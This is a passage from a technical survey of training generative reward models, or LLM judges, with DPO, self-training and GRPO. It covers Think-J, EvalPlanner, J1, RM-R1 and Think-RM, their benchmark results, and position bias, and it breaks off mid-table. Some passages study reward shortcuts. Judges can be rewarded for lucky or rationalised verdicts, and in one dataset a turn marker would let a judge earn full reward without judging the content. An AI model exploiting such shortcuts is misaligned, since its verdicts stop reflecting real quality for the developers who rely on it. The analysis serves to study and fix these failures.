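One way around this is to have a model write the missing judgment. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model, called a critic, to write a rationale for any verdict it is given. When the judge is right, the critic writes a rationale for the wrong verdict, which becomes the rejected judgment, and when the judge is wrong, it writes one for the right verdict, which becomes the preferred judgment. The judge then trains on the sum of the DPO loss and the supervised loss. Con-J, a judge from 2024, used a similar method, giving the model a hint about the answer when ordinary sampling didn't produce both correct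 and incorrect judgments.

Training with Think-J's offline method on about 9,800 pairs from HelpSteer2 raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge from 68.8% to 83.2% on RewardBench, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 judge from 77.4% to 83.3%. Supervised training on correct rationales alone reached 74.8% and 79.8%, so the wrong judgments accounted for much of the gain. The critic contributed less. In a run reported in an earlier version of the paper, *Think-J* (2025), both judgments came from ordinary sampling, and the judges still scored 81.2% and 81.7%. Without the supervised term, the scores were 81.2% and 82.5%. Repeating the offline procedure for three rounds gained nothing on HelpSteer2 (83.2%, 82.5%, 83.2%) and 1.6 points on HH-RLHF.

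EvalPlanner, the judge whose training pairs J1 reused, splits its rationale into a plan for evaluating answers to the request and an execution of that plan, which ends in a verdict. Its training samples several plans for each pair and several executions of each plan, then uses DPO to favor those that end in the correct verdict. For the autumn leaves request, one plan might begin by counting words and another by comparing how well the answers explain chlorophyll. Training favors the first plan only if its executions end in the correct verdict more often.

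### Four variants from the same base model

Mahan and colleagues compared most of these methods directly, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They trained four kinds of judge:

- a judge with no rationale, trained on the verdict token;
- a "Rationalizer", trained on rationales that a model had written after seeing the label;
- STaR-SFT, trained on the judge's own correct judgments;
- STaR-DPO, trained to prefer its own correct judgments to its own incorrect ones.

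They ran the experiment once with UltraFeedback, about 61,000 pairs of general requests, and once with UltraInteract, the maths, code and logic pairs from their comparison with scalar models. For the variants that write rationales, they split each dataset into three parts, and in each round the latest judge worked on a part it had not seen.

After training on UltraFeedback, the judge with no rationale scored 73–74% on held-out pairs from the same dataset, about the same as a scalar model. STaR-DPO scored 73.9%, while STaR-SFT scored 67.4%, no better than the untrained judge at 67.8%. On RewardBench, which tests the judges on unfamiliar data, STaR-DPO scored highest at 81.9%, followed by the judge with no rationale at 78.9% and the untrained judge at 77.8%. The Rationalizer matched STaR-DPO on UltraFeedback but scored only 69.5% on RewardBench.

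Much of STaR-DPO's lead there came from taking a majority vote over 32 judgments. With a single judgment per pair, it scored 79.2%, about the same as the judge with no rationale. In this experiment, learning to write rationales helped on unfamiliar general requests mainly because it made voting useful.

The results after training on UltraInteract differ more sharply. The table gives accuracy by round, again with 32 votes:

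| Judge and test set | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| STaR-SFT, held-out UltraInteract | 75.0% | 79.2% | 80.1% |
| STaR-SFT, RewardBench | 74.2% | 74.5% | 72.0% |
| STaR-DPO, held-out UltraInteract | 86.5% | 88.4% | 90.2% |
| STaR-DPO, RewardBench | 78.0% | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| Rationalizer, held-out UltraInteract | 85.1% | 88.6% | 90.8% |
| Rationalizer, RewardBench | 68.6% | 61.4% | 58.2% |

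The Rationalizer did best on the held-out pairs, but by the third round it was not far above guessing on RewardBench. The judge with no rationale also generalised poorly, scoring 70.8% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, below the untrained judge's 76.6%. STaR-DPO generalised best, though it scored 75.0% on the other RewardBench categories, below the untrained judge's 78.0%.

It is not clear why filtering had no effect for STaR-SFT on UltraFeedback when it worked well for the Self-Taught Evaluator. The two experiments differ in model size, the source of the first judgments and the kind of pairs. Filtering helped on UltraInteract and on the constructed WildChat pairs, where one answer is worse for a fairly definite reason. UltraFeedback's labels depend more on taste, so a correct verdict there may be weaker evidence that the rationale is worth imitating.

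### Rationales written with the label in view

To get training text for the Rationalizer, Mahan and colleagues asked a model to explain why the answer labelled better beats the other one. This always produces a rationale, even for pairs on which every sampled judgment would be wrong. But the model sees the label before it writes, so the rationale may only justify the label. For example, a capable model asked why answer B is better in the autumn leaves pair could praise B's account of carotenoids and never mention the word limit.

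The judge has to imitate such text without seeing the label. Let $q(z \mid x, A, B, v)$ be the probability that the writer produces rationale $z$ when told that $v$ is the right verdict, and let $P(v \mid x, A, B)$ be the probability that the pair has the label $v$. A judge that imitates the training text perfectly writes rationales with probability

$$\pi_\theta(z \mid x, A, B) = \sum_{v} P(v \mid x, A, B)\; q(z \mid x, A, B, v)$$

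A judge would get the same result by first choosing a verdict from the probabilities that verdict-token fine-tuning learns and then writing a case for it, so the rationale would not improve accuracy. The UltraFeedback results fit this account, since the Rationalizer scored about as well on held-out pairs as the judge with no rationale. But real judges imitate imperfectly, and writing about both answers may still bring up details that change the verdict.

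Another explanation, which Mahan and colleagues suggest, is that the judge generalised poorly because the rationales were unlike those it would write itself. It may have learned to write that way for familiar pairs but less so for new ones. A separate test partly supports this. A judge trained entirely on correct judgments that GPT-4 wrote without seeing the label scored 70.5% on RewardBench, below the untrained judge. When they used GPT-4's judgments for only the first round and the judge's own for the next two, the score reached 78.3%. But when a larger Llama model supplied the first round, the score fell from 77.1% to 63.4% over the next two, even though the judge was then training on its own judgments.

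The learning rate is another, simpler possible cause. Mahan and colleagues list a rate for the Rationalizer that is 20 times as high as the rate for the other judges. A high learning rate can improve the fit to familiar data while damaging what the model had already learned, and the table shows this pattern. Without a run at the same learning rate, the experiment can't show that seeing the label did the harm.

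Later work is more favorable. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained what they call a preference-proving model to explain labels, using the annotators' written reasons in HelpSteer3. This model then wrote rationales for a million labelled pairs that had none, and they trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on these explained pairs. In three further rounds, the judge labelled 500,000 new pairs by majority vote, the preference-proving model explained those labels, and they retrained the judge on the enlarged collection.

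For each label, they sampled four explanations and kept the one with the highest score, where $s$ stands for the prompt and both answers and $\psi$ for the explaining model's weights:

$$\text{Score}(z) = -\frac{\log \pi_\psi(z \mid s, v)}{\log \pi_\psi(z)}$$

The score favors text that is probable given this pair and label but improbable on its own. Suppose a specific explanation has a log-probability of −50 given the pair and label and −100 on its own. Its score is −0.5. A generic explanation, such as "A is clearer and more helpful", might have log-probabilities of −18 and −20, for a lower score of −0.9. This selects against empty praise, but it doesn't check whether the explanation is true, so a specific false claim could score well.

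The finished judge scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, compared with 80.4% for a version trained on the labels without rationales. Explanations written with the label in view should not have helped this much if they only justified a verdict the judge had already chosen. The source of the explanations also mattered. In a smaller test with 100,000 labelled pairs, judges scored 64.7% when a prompted GPT-4o wrote the explanations, 66.2% with a prompted DeepSeek-R1, and 74.3% with the 14-billion-parameter model trained on the human annotators' reasons. All three models saw the label, so seeing it can't explain the difference. The annotators' reasons may have taught the 14-billion-parameter model which details matter to readers, or may only have made its explanations more consistent and easier to imitate.

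Showing the label to the model that writes the judgments also makes training more vulnerable to label errors. Suppose a label is wrong and a judge that hasn't seen it picks the better answer 90% of the time. With eight samples, there is a 43% chance that every judgment contradicts the label, in which case filtering drops the pair. But a model that is shown the wrong label will write a fluent argument for the worse answer every time.

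### Lucky judgments

Filtering avoids explanations written after the fact, but it doesn't separate sound judgments from lucky guesses. Zhang and colleagues found that rationales passing a filter on the verdict were still often poor, and they attributed this to random guessing.

Suppose each of the eight judgments on a pair is either sound, and therefore correct, or a guess with an even chance of being correct. Two wrong judgments then suggest about four guesses in total, so about two of the six correct judgments are lucky. Roughly a third of the judgments the filter keeps are therefore unsound, and taking more samples doesn't change this share.

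The loop also almost never discards a pair that the judge can't assess. A judge that guesses on every pair gets at least one correct verdict in eight samples 99.6% of the time, and with the 15 samples in *Self-Taught Evaluators* it would get none right on only about one pair in 33,000. Only pairs on which the judge is consistently wrong tend to drop out. The rest go into the training set with a rationale that may only justify a guess, and training on it makes the judge more likely to write similar rationales in the next round.

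DPO doesn't solve this. If it pairs a lucky guess for A with an unlucky guess for B, the two texts differ systematically mainly in their verdicts, so the judge learns to favor A over B in this case without learning why. Training on many such pairs could still teach it something if the correct judgments are better reasoned on average, which is probably why DPO works at all.

A stricter filter might keep a pair only if at least seven of its eight judgments are correct. A judge that guesses at random would pass on 3.5% of pairs. However, the filter would also remove most of the difficult pairs, and it would keep correct judgments that result from a consistent bias. For example, a judge that always prefers the shorter answer gets all eight judgments right on the autumn leaves pair without counting the words.

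To address this problem, Zhang and colleagues gave the model that wrote the training rationales a reference solution, one that reaches the right final result. They then filtered the rationales by verdict and removed the reference from the training examples. A reference solution helps the model find the step where another solution goes wrong, whereas a label only marks that solution as wrong. No such reference exists for a story or a piece of advice. Other developers build DPO pairs by scoring the rationales themselves. Measurements of how often correct verdicts rest on unsound reasons suggest that such scoring is needed.

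### From fixed samples to online training

Methods that sample judgments in rounds train the judge on text from an older version of itself. By the end of a round, the judge may no longer make the mistakes that DPO is still correcting, and it may make new ones that aren't in the data. GRPO samples new groups of judgments throughout training and uses each whole group at once, but like DPO it gets no signal from a group whose verdicts are all correct or all wrong.

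Huang and colleagues tested both approaches on the same data. GRPO reached 84.1% on RewardBench with the Llama judge and 85.3% with the Qwen judge, ahead of the offline method by 0.9 and 2.0 points. PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm, reached only 73.2% and 79.8%, so sampling during training does not guarantee a better judge. Huang and colleagues recommend GRPO, partly because repeated offline rounds make training cumbersome.

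Supervised training is still used as a first stage. Before GRPO, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their judges on rationales that DeepSeek-R1 had written for 707 selected pairs. This fine-tuning alone raised the Llama judge from 68.8% to 76.5%. GRPO then raised it to 84.1%, compared with 80.8% when the fine-tuning was skipped. GRAM-R² used no reinforcement learning and scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, slightly higher than the 83.9% of RM-R1, which is four times its size and was trained with reinforcement learning. However, the two had very different training data, and GRAM-R² was trained on 2.5 million pairs.

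## Reinforcement learning with verdict correctness as the reward

In 2025, several groups began to train judges with reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, a method that had just made language models much better at maths. The judge writes its own rationales and a program checks the verdict, so nobody has to supply reasoning for the judge to imitate.

### A labelled pair as a problem with a known answer

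Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the standard setup for training on maths, uses a question, its correct answer, and a program that compares the model's final answer with the correct one (*Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The program gives a positive reward only when the final answer is right, regardless of the working.

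A preference pair fits the same setup. The question is the prompt and both responses, and the correct answer is the letter of the response labelled as better. The program reads the verdict at the end of the judgment and checks that it matches the label. The prompt can be about anything, even a request for a story, because the program only has to check the judge's choice, not grade the responses itself. Whitehouse and colleagues used this conversion to train J1 on ordinary chat requests as well as maths.

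With a reward of 1 or 0, maximising the average reward means maximising the probability of a correct output, as *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) points out. For a judge, that probability is a sum over every rationale it might write:

$$\Pr(v = v^{\star}) = \sum_{z} \pi_\theta(z \mid x, A, B)\;\pi_\theta(v^{\star} \mid x, A, B, z)$$

A rationale adds to the sum if the judge is likely to write it and likely to reach the labelled verdict after it, whether or not the rationale is sound. This makes the method convenient, because developers have many labels but few good rationales.

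### One training step

All the judges discussed here use GRPO. For each pair, one step of training goes as follows:

1. The current judge samples a group of $G$ judgments on the pair.
2. A program gives each judgment its correctness reward $r_i$, either 1 or 0.
3. The program standardises the rewards within the group, which turns each reward into an advantage.
4. The update raises the probability of every token in judgments with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every token in judgments with a negative one.

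The advantage of judgment $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Six of the eight judgments on the autumn leaves pair pick A, the labelled answer. The mean reward is therefore 6/8 = 0.75, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} = 0.433$. Each correct judgment has an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.433 = +0.58, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.75)/0.433 = −1.73. The six positive advantages add up to 3.46, and the two negative ones add up to −3.46.

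The rarer outcome always gets the larger advantage:

| Correct judgments out of eight | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

A single correct verdict has a strong effect on training when the judge nearly always gets that pair wrong. Training on pairs it nearly always gets right mostly suppresses the occasional mistake.

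The group's mean replaces a second network that PPO, the older algorithm, trains to predict the expected reward. This network is typically as large as the model itself. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) estimates that removing it roughly halves the memory and computation needed for training.

Some developers give wrong verdicts a reward of −1 instead of 0. In GRPO this doesn't change the advantages, because standardising the rewards cancels the shift and rescaling. With rewards of +1 and −1, the same group has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.866, so the advantages are still +0.58 and −1.73.

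Whitehouse and colleagues got different scores when they added a negative reward for wrong verdicts to the 8-billion-parameter J1. Accuracy fell from 73.4% to 70.8% on RM-Bench and from 48.3% to 42.0% on FollowBenchEval, a set of 205 pairs that test whether a judge notices broken constraints. It rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on JudgeBench and barely changed on RewardBench. Unless judgments without a readable verdict received a third reward value, the two runs had the same advantages, so these gaps are mostly chance and show roughly how much two identical training runs can differ, especially on small test sets.

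### The clipped objective

Sampling judgments is expensive, so developers usually make several updates with each batch. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, a family of judges with 7 to 32 billion parameters, sample judgments on 1,024 pairs at a time and split them into mini-batches of 128, which gives eight updates per batch. After the first update, the judge is no longer quite the model that wrote the judgments. GRPO keeps track of the change with a ratio for each token, where $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of judgment $i$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the copy of the judge that did the sampling:

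$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, A, B, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, A, B, y_{i,<t})}$$

With $T_i$ for the number of tokens in judgment $i$, training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

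The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Chen and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.50 when the judge sampled it. If the token is in a correct judgment, the objective rewards raising its probability to 0.60 but no further. If the judgment is wrong, the objective rewards lowering the probability to 0.40 but no further. Clipping limits how much a single batch can change a token's probability, but the next batch starts from the new probabilities, so the total change over a whole run can still be large.

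The last term penalizes the judge for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the judge before reinforcement learning. Its weight $\beta$ varies widely. Whitehouse and colleagues used 0.01 for the 8-billion-parameter J1 and 0 for the 70-billion-parameter version, to let the larger model explore more. Removing the penalty lowered the smaller judge's score on RM-Bench from 73.4% to 69.8% but changed its other scores by less than a point.

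Dividing by $T_i$ spreads each judgment's advantage over its length. A wrong judgment of 1,000 tokens is therefore penalized one-tenth as much per token as a wrong judgment of 100 tokens with the same advantage.

### Groups that agree teach nothing

If all eight judgments are correct, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero if all eight are wrong. (The standard deviation is zero in both cases, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.) Only the penalty in the objective still acts on such a pair, pulling the judge back toward the reference model.

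Judgments in smaller groups are more often all correct or all incorrect. If each judgment is correct with a probability of 75%, a group contains both correct and incorrect judgments 90% of the time with eight samples, 87% with the seven that Chen and colleagues draw, and 76% with the five that Whitehouse and colleagues draw. At 95%, the figures are 34%, 30% and 23%. As the judge improves, more of the computation therefore goes into groups that produce no learning signal. More training on the same pairs also can't easily fix a mistake that the judge makes consistently. A judge that always prefers the longer answer will pick B in the autumn leaves pair every time, and GRPO needs at least one judgment for A before it can change anything.

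### Every sentence gets the same credit

The advantage is computed for the whole judgment, so every token gets the same value. Suppose a judgment reads: "B has 29 words, which breaks the limit. A has a friendlier tone. A also explains more of the chemistry. A is better." The word count is correct and relevant, the remark about tone is irrelevant, and the claim about chemistry is false, but all three get an advantage of +0.58. As with DPO, a correct word count is penalized if the verdict after it is wrong, in this case with an advantage of −1.73.

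GRPO can still separate useful sentences from useless ones, but only statistically, over many judgments. Let $p$ be the share of correct judgments in the group, $f_+$ the share of correct judgments that contain a certain remark, and $f_-$ the share of wrong judgments that contain it. If one ignores differences in length, the advantages of all the judgments with that remark add up to

$$G\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\big(f_+ - f_-\big)$$

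If five of the six correct judgments and one of the two wrong ones count the words, the total for counting is 8 × 0.433 × (5/6 − 1/2), or about +1.2. If three of the six correct judgments and one of the two wrong ones mention the friendly tone, the total for mentioning it is zero. Training encourages whatever is more common in correct judgments than in wrong ones. That will often be a good reason, but it can also be a habit that happens to accompany the right letter in this dataset.

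Chen and colleagues found an extreme case in Skywork Reward Preference, a popular collection of about 80,000 pairs. In roughly 30% of the pairs, mostly maths and code, the rejected answers consistently contained a marker that opens a conversation turn, while the preferred answers did not. A judge could have earned the full reward on these pairs by looking for the marker, even if what it wrote about the mathematics was wrong. Chen and colleagues removed these pairs before training.

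### Five recipes

Like J1 and RM-R1, three other judges from 2025 use the correctness of the verdict as their only or main reward. *Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains an 8-billion-parameter judge to write rationales of a thousand tokens or more. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) presents judges of 7 and 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek-GRM, from *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), writes principles for judging the request, criticises each answer against them, and scores each answer from 1 to 10.

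| Judge | Starting model | Training in reasoning before GRPO | Reward | Pairs for GRPO | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| J1, 70B | Llama 3.3 | None | 1 or 0 | 22,000 | 93.3% |
| RM-R1, 32B | Qwen 2.5 | 8,700 judgments from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 | +1 or −1 | 64,000 | 91.4% |
| RM-R1, 32B, second version | Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | General reasoning only | +1 or −1 | about 72,000 | 90.9% |
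| Reward Reasoning Model, 32B | Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | General reasoning only | +1 or −1 | about 420,000 | 91.2% |
| Think-RM, 8B | Llama 3.1 | 6,000 judgments from QwQ-32B | 1 or 0 | 6,000 | 86.4% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | Gemma 2 | Sampled judgments, filtered by the label | +1 if the best answer scores highest, otherwise −1 | 237,000 | 86.0% |

The scores are for one judgment per pair. They can't be used to rank the recipes, because the models differ in size and starting ability. Whitehouse and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose which version of J1 to keep, which inflates its score there. The table does show that a large dataset isn't necessary, since J1 used about a nineteenth as many pairs as the Reward Reasoning Model.

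Some developers added a reward for following the output format, but it made little difference. Whitehouse and colleagues saw slightly lower scores on most tests, and Chen and colleagues saw no significant change. Liu and colleagues did not use this reward and instead increased the penalty for diverging from the reference model to keep the format intact.

The recipes differ most in what happens before GRPO. Chen and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write judgments for about 12% of the training pairs. About a quarter reached the wrong verdict, so they gave OpenAI's o3 those judgments and the right answers and had it write corrected versions. They then trained the Qwen judge to imitate the resulting judgments before reinforcement learning. For Think-RM, Hong and colleagues sampled ten judgments per pair from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and kept the longest one with the correct verdict. They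 dropped pairs on which all ten were wrong, which cut about 10,000 pairs to 6,000. Keeping the longest judgment produced a more accurate judge on every test than keeping the shortest, but the judge's output was longer.

*Reward Reasoning Model* describes its judges as learning without reasoning traces as training data, which is true only of reasoning about preferences. The starting model had already learned to reason from about 800,000 examples written by DeepSeek-R1, so reinforcement learning did not have to teach it how to work through a problem.

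DeepSeek-GRM's first stage resembles the self-training loop. Liu and colleagues sampled judgments from existing generative reward models and discarded the wrong ones, along with any pair on which every judgment was right. For pairs that were too hard, they added the label to the instructions. Judgments made with the label sometimes reached a verdict without fully working through the critique, especially on reasoning tasks. They give this as a reason to follow up with reinforcement learning.

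### How much the first stage contributes

Chen and colleagues tested the stages separately on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 85.8% on RewardBench before any training. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score to 89.5%. Adding instructions to write out criteria and to sort requests into chat and reasoning raised it to 90.8%, and training the model to imitate the stronger models before reinforcement learning raised it to 91.4%. By these figures, reinforcement learning alone supplied 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained and imitation supplied 0.6, though Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient. The benefit of imitation was clearest on ordinary chat, where reinforcement learning had lowered accuracy from 95.8% to 92.5% and the full recipe restored it to 95.3%. That category has only 358 pairs, so the recovery amounts to about ten more pairs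 judged correctly.

Imitation may matter more for stability. When Chen and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter judge with reinforcement learning alone, its judgments grew steadily longer and its reward dropped sharply near the end of training. When imitation came first, the reward rose smoothly. They also argue that small models rarely produce good criteria for chat requests on their own. If so, GRPO has few good criteria to reinforce.

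Seen from the other side, GRPO adds a modest amount once a judge has learned to imitate good judgments. DeepSeek-GRM went from 84.5% to 86.0% on RewardBench. Think-RM's results, all from the version that picks A or B, show where the gain is largest:

| Test set | Untrained | After imitation | After GRPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HelpSteer2, the source of the training pairs | 67.5% | 74.9% | 81.5% |
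| HelpSteer3 | 65.3% | 71.5% | 73.3% |
| RewardBench | 71.0% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| RM-Bench | 63.8% | 75.2% | 75.1% |

GRPO added almost 7 points of accuracy on familiar data, about 1 on RewardBench and none on RM-Bench. Hong and colleagues write that it substantially improved accuracy on unfamiliar tests, but these figures hardly support that. The judge did need much less compute after GRPO, because its average judgment on RM-Bench shrank from 3,229 tokens to 1,799 with no real loss of accuracy. A good part of what it had copied from QwQ-32B was therefore unnecessary.

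J1 started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model as Think-RM, was trained without a teacher, and scored slightly lower, with 85.7% on RewardBench and 73.4% on RM-Bench. Its rationales averaged around 500 tokens late in training. The remaining gap is weak evidence of a difference between the methods, because the two groups measured the Llama model before this training at 54.0% and 63.8% on RM-Bench and so must have run the test differently.

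### Comparisons that isolate the method

EvalPlanner and J1 learned from the same 22,000 pairs. EvalPlanner used two rounds of DPO on sampled judgments, and J1 used GRPO. PPE gives the broadest comparison:

| Judge | PPE | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| EvalPlanner, 8B | 54.1% | 83.0% | 68.1% | 30.2% |
| J1, 8B | 59.8% | 85.7% | 73.4% | 42.0% |
| EvalPlanner, 70B | 67.9% | 93.8% | 82.1% | 56.6% |
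| J1, 70B | 69.6% | 93.3% | 82.7% | 60.0% |

The JudgeBench figures are position-consistent accuracy, which counts a pair only if the judge is right in both orders.

At 8 billion parameters, GRPO clearly beats DPO. The DPO judge scored 54.1% on PPE, below the untrained Llama model's 55.5%. At 70 billion parameters, GRPO's lead shrinks to 1.7 points on PPE, and DPO is slightly ahead on RewardBench. A larger model probably writes enough good judgments for DPO to learn from at the start, while a smaller one needs to keep sampling new judgments as it improves.

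The judges also had different instructions, since EvalPlanner must write a plan before carrying it out. Whitehouse and colleagues checked whether this mattered by training the smaller J1 with a plan-first prompt. This version scored about 59.0% on PPE, so the prompt accounts for less than one point of the 5.7-point gap. J1 also saw each pair in both orders, which added about another point on the part of PPE with checkable answers. Most of the gap at this size therefore seems to come from the training method, though the two judges may also have used different amounts of computation.

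Raychev and colleagues found a far larger difference. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to judge pairs of stories, with labels from their 32-billion-parameter evaluator, and compared four versions on the same labels:

| Training | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---:|
| None | 60.0% |
| STaR (imitating its own correct judgments) | 60.7% |
| Distillation (imitating rationales from Qwen3-32B) | 64.7% |
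| GRPO, eight judgments per pair | 83.2% |

STaR's failure is expected if many of the correct judgments it trains on are lucky. Suppose every judgment is either sound or a coin toss. A judge that is right 60% of the time is then guessing on 80% of its judgments, and two thirds of the correct judgments that the filter keeps are lucky, so the judge mostly learns to imitate its own guesses. GRPO starts from the same weak judge, but it also makes wrong judgments less likely, and it samples again after each batch, when the judge is already slightly better.

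Distillation has a different weakness. The labels reflect preferences that the 32-billion-parameter evaluator learned from Reddit votes, but the rationales came from a general model that probably doesn't share them. Copying the rationales therefore teaches the small judge how to discuss stories but little about which ones the evaluator prefers.

Some of GRPO's 23-point gain must come from familiarity with the evaluator's preferences rather than better reasoning. GRPO can teach those preferences by rewarding the verdict, whatever the rationale contains. In the same study, judges trained to name only the letter, with no rationale, also improved substantially on the untrained models, though they stayed below the GRPO judges at every size. Much of what the labels contain can evidently be learned without writing about the stories. The test pairs also came from the same source and evaluator as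 the training pairs, and Raychev and colleagues don't claim to have tuned the other methods exhaustively.

RM-R1 provides a third comparison, starting with a judge already trained to imitate Claude and o3. This judge averaged 79.2% over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, which tests helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 everyday scenarios. Further training with GRPO on the full dataset raised the average to 81.2%, while fine-tuning on the verdict alone with the same data lowered it to 77.8%. GRPO scored much higher than fine-tuning on RMB (73.0% against 65.4%) but only slightly higher on RewardBench (91.4% against 91.2%), so testing on RewardBench alone would have shown little of GRPO's advantage.

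### What the trained judges write

Whitehouse and colleagues report that J1 learned four habits, which appear in its rationales: it lists criteria for a good answer, writes its own reference answer, compares the two candidates with it, and rechecks whether they are correct. But the prompt already asks for the criteria, a detailed comparison and, "when helpful", a reference answer. Only the rechecking goes beyond the instructions, so the list reflects the prompt more than the reward. To find out what training added, one would have to count how often the untrained Llama model does the same with the same prompt.

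The rationales in Think-RM show more spontaneous self-correction. In one, the judge compares two recipes for an Indonesian tofu dish and at first favors B because A breaks off before the end. It then begins to move away from B because B lists only ordinary soy sauce, while A includes kecap manis, a sweet soy sauce typical of the dish. In another, it gets stuck checking a geometry problem, tries a different approach, finds the answer 315, and rejects the response that gives 363. Before reinforcement learning, the judge was trained to imitate QwQ-32B's longest rationales, which Hong and colleagues chose partly because they contain this kind of self-correction. The self-correction persisted as GRPO shortened the rationales, but there is little reason to think GRPO created it.

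*Reward Reasoning Model* provides better evidence that written reasoning matters, because it includes judges trained on the same data and from the same starting models to give a verdict with no reasoning. Over all of RewardBench, reasoning added only 0.8 points at 32 billion parameters and 2.0 at 7 billion. On the reasoning questions alone, it added 7.4 and 10.5 points. The larger judge did worse with reasoning than without it on the difficult chat questions (81.1% against 85.1%), as did the smaller judge on safety (80.7% against 85.5%). Reasoning seems to help a judge mainly on problems that have to be worked out. These results give no sign that a longer rationale improves verdicts on advice, tone or refusals.

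Chen and colleagues likewise found that a 14-billion-parameter judge became more accurate as they raised its output limit in steps from 512 to 8,192 tokens. They trained and tested each version with the same limit. Even so, a model that already tends to reason at length may sometimes reach the 512-token limit before giving a verdict, which would exaggerate the benefit of extra length.

Chen and colleagues also published two judgments on the same pair that show how different the rationales can be. A user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Answer A is a bare list of eleven, and answer B explains seven. A judge trained with reinforcement learning alone used three criteria (relevance, comprehensiveness and clarity) and chose A for its wide range of symptoms. RM-R1's rationale gave accuracy the greatest weight and counted skin lesions and vision loss against A as not typical of the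 disease. It chose B, the labelled answer. Chen and colleagues credit the imitation stage for the better criteria. But the objection to vision loss is doubtful, because sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause loss of sight. The rationale also omits that A mentions swollen hands and feet, a well-known early sign of the disease that B leaves out. RM-R1's judgment still receives a correctness reward of 1, because its verdict matches the label.

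## Response order, ties and scores

A judge can earn most of the correctness reward even if its verdict partly depends on which answer it reads first. The reward also can't represent a slight preference or a tie. Developers have changed the reward in several ways to address these problems, and one of the changes had no effect.

### Position bias

A judge has a position bias if its verdict depends on the order of the two answers. *BayesJudge* (2026) measured this bias in three prompted models by showing them summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs. On 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second both times, and on only one it chose whichever came first. GPT-4o-mini also favored the second summary (273 pairs to 27), while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was more balanced (68 to 38). According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based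 LLM Reasoning* (2026), the bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality.

Training on correct verdicts doesn't reliably remove a judge's sensitivity to response order. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model on the instruction-following part of PPE. The judge scored 75.8% in one order and 29.6% in the other, for an average of about 53%, barely better than guessing. Reversing the order also changed the score of a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 by 11.9 points on InfoBench, another instruction-following test.

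Accuracy measured in a single response order can hide a judge's sensitivity to that order. Whitehouse and colleagues found that the untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 54.7% on PPE Correctness in one order and 54.1% with every pair reversed, yet its verdict changed on 44.1% of the pairs. If the better answer comes first in about half the pairs, a bias toward the first answer raises accuracy on those pairs about as much as it lowers accuracy on the rest.

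Position-consistent accuracy reveals this because it counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer has a static accuracy of 50% but a position-consistent accuracy of zero. A judge that guesses at random gets 50% and 25%. The Llama model got 30.2%, about what it would get if its verdicts in the two orders were independent (0.547 × 0.541 = 29.6%).

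### Training on both orders

The simplest remedy is to include each pair in the training data twice, once in each order. Suppose A is the better answer and a judge picks whichever answer comes first 90% of the time. It is right 90% of the time when A comes first and 10% of the time when A comes second. GRPO standardises the rewards for each order separately. If a share $p$ of the $G$ judgments in a group are correct, the advantages of the correct ones add up to $G\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is $0.3G$ in both orders. One group pushes the judge toward the first answer and the other pushes it equally toward the second, so the effects on position cancel, while both groups make it more likely to pick A. But if the judge always picks the first answer, every judgment within a group gets the same reward, so it learns nothing from either group.

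Showing each pair in one random order gives the same balance on average over a large dataset. This may be why adding the second order helped J1 so little on PPE Correctness. Whitehouse and colleagues also tried a stricter reward, which is 1 only if the judge is correct in both orders. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter judges:

| Training | PPE Correctness, each order | PPE Correctness, right in both | PPE Correctness, verdict changed | JudgeBench, right in both |
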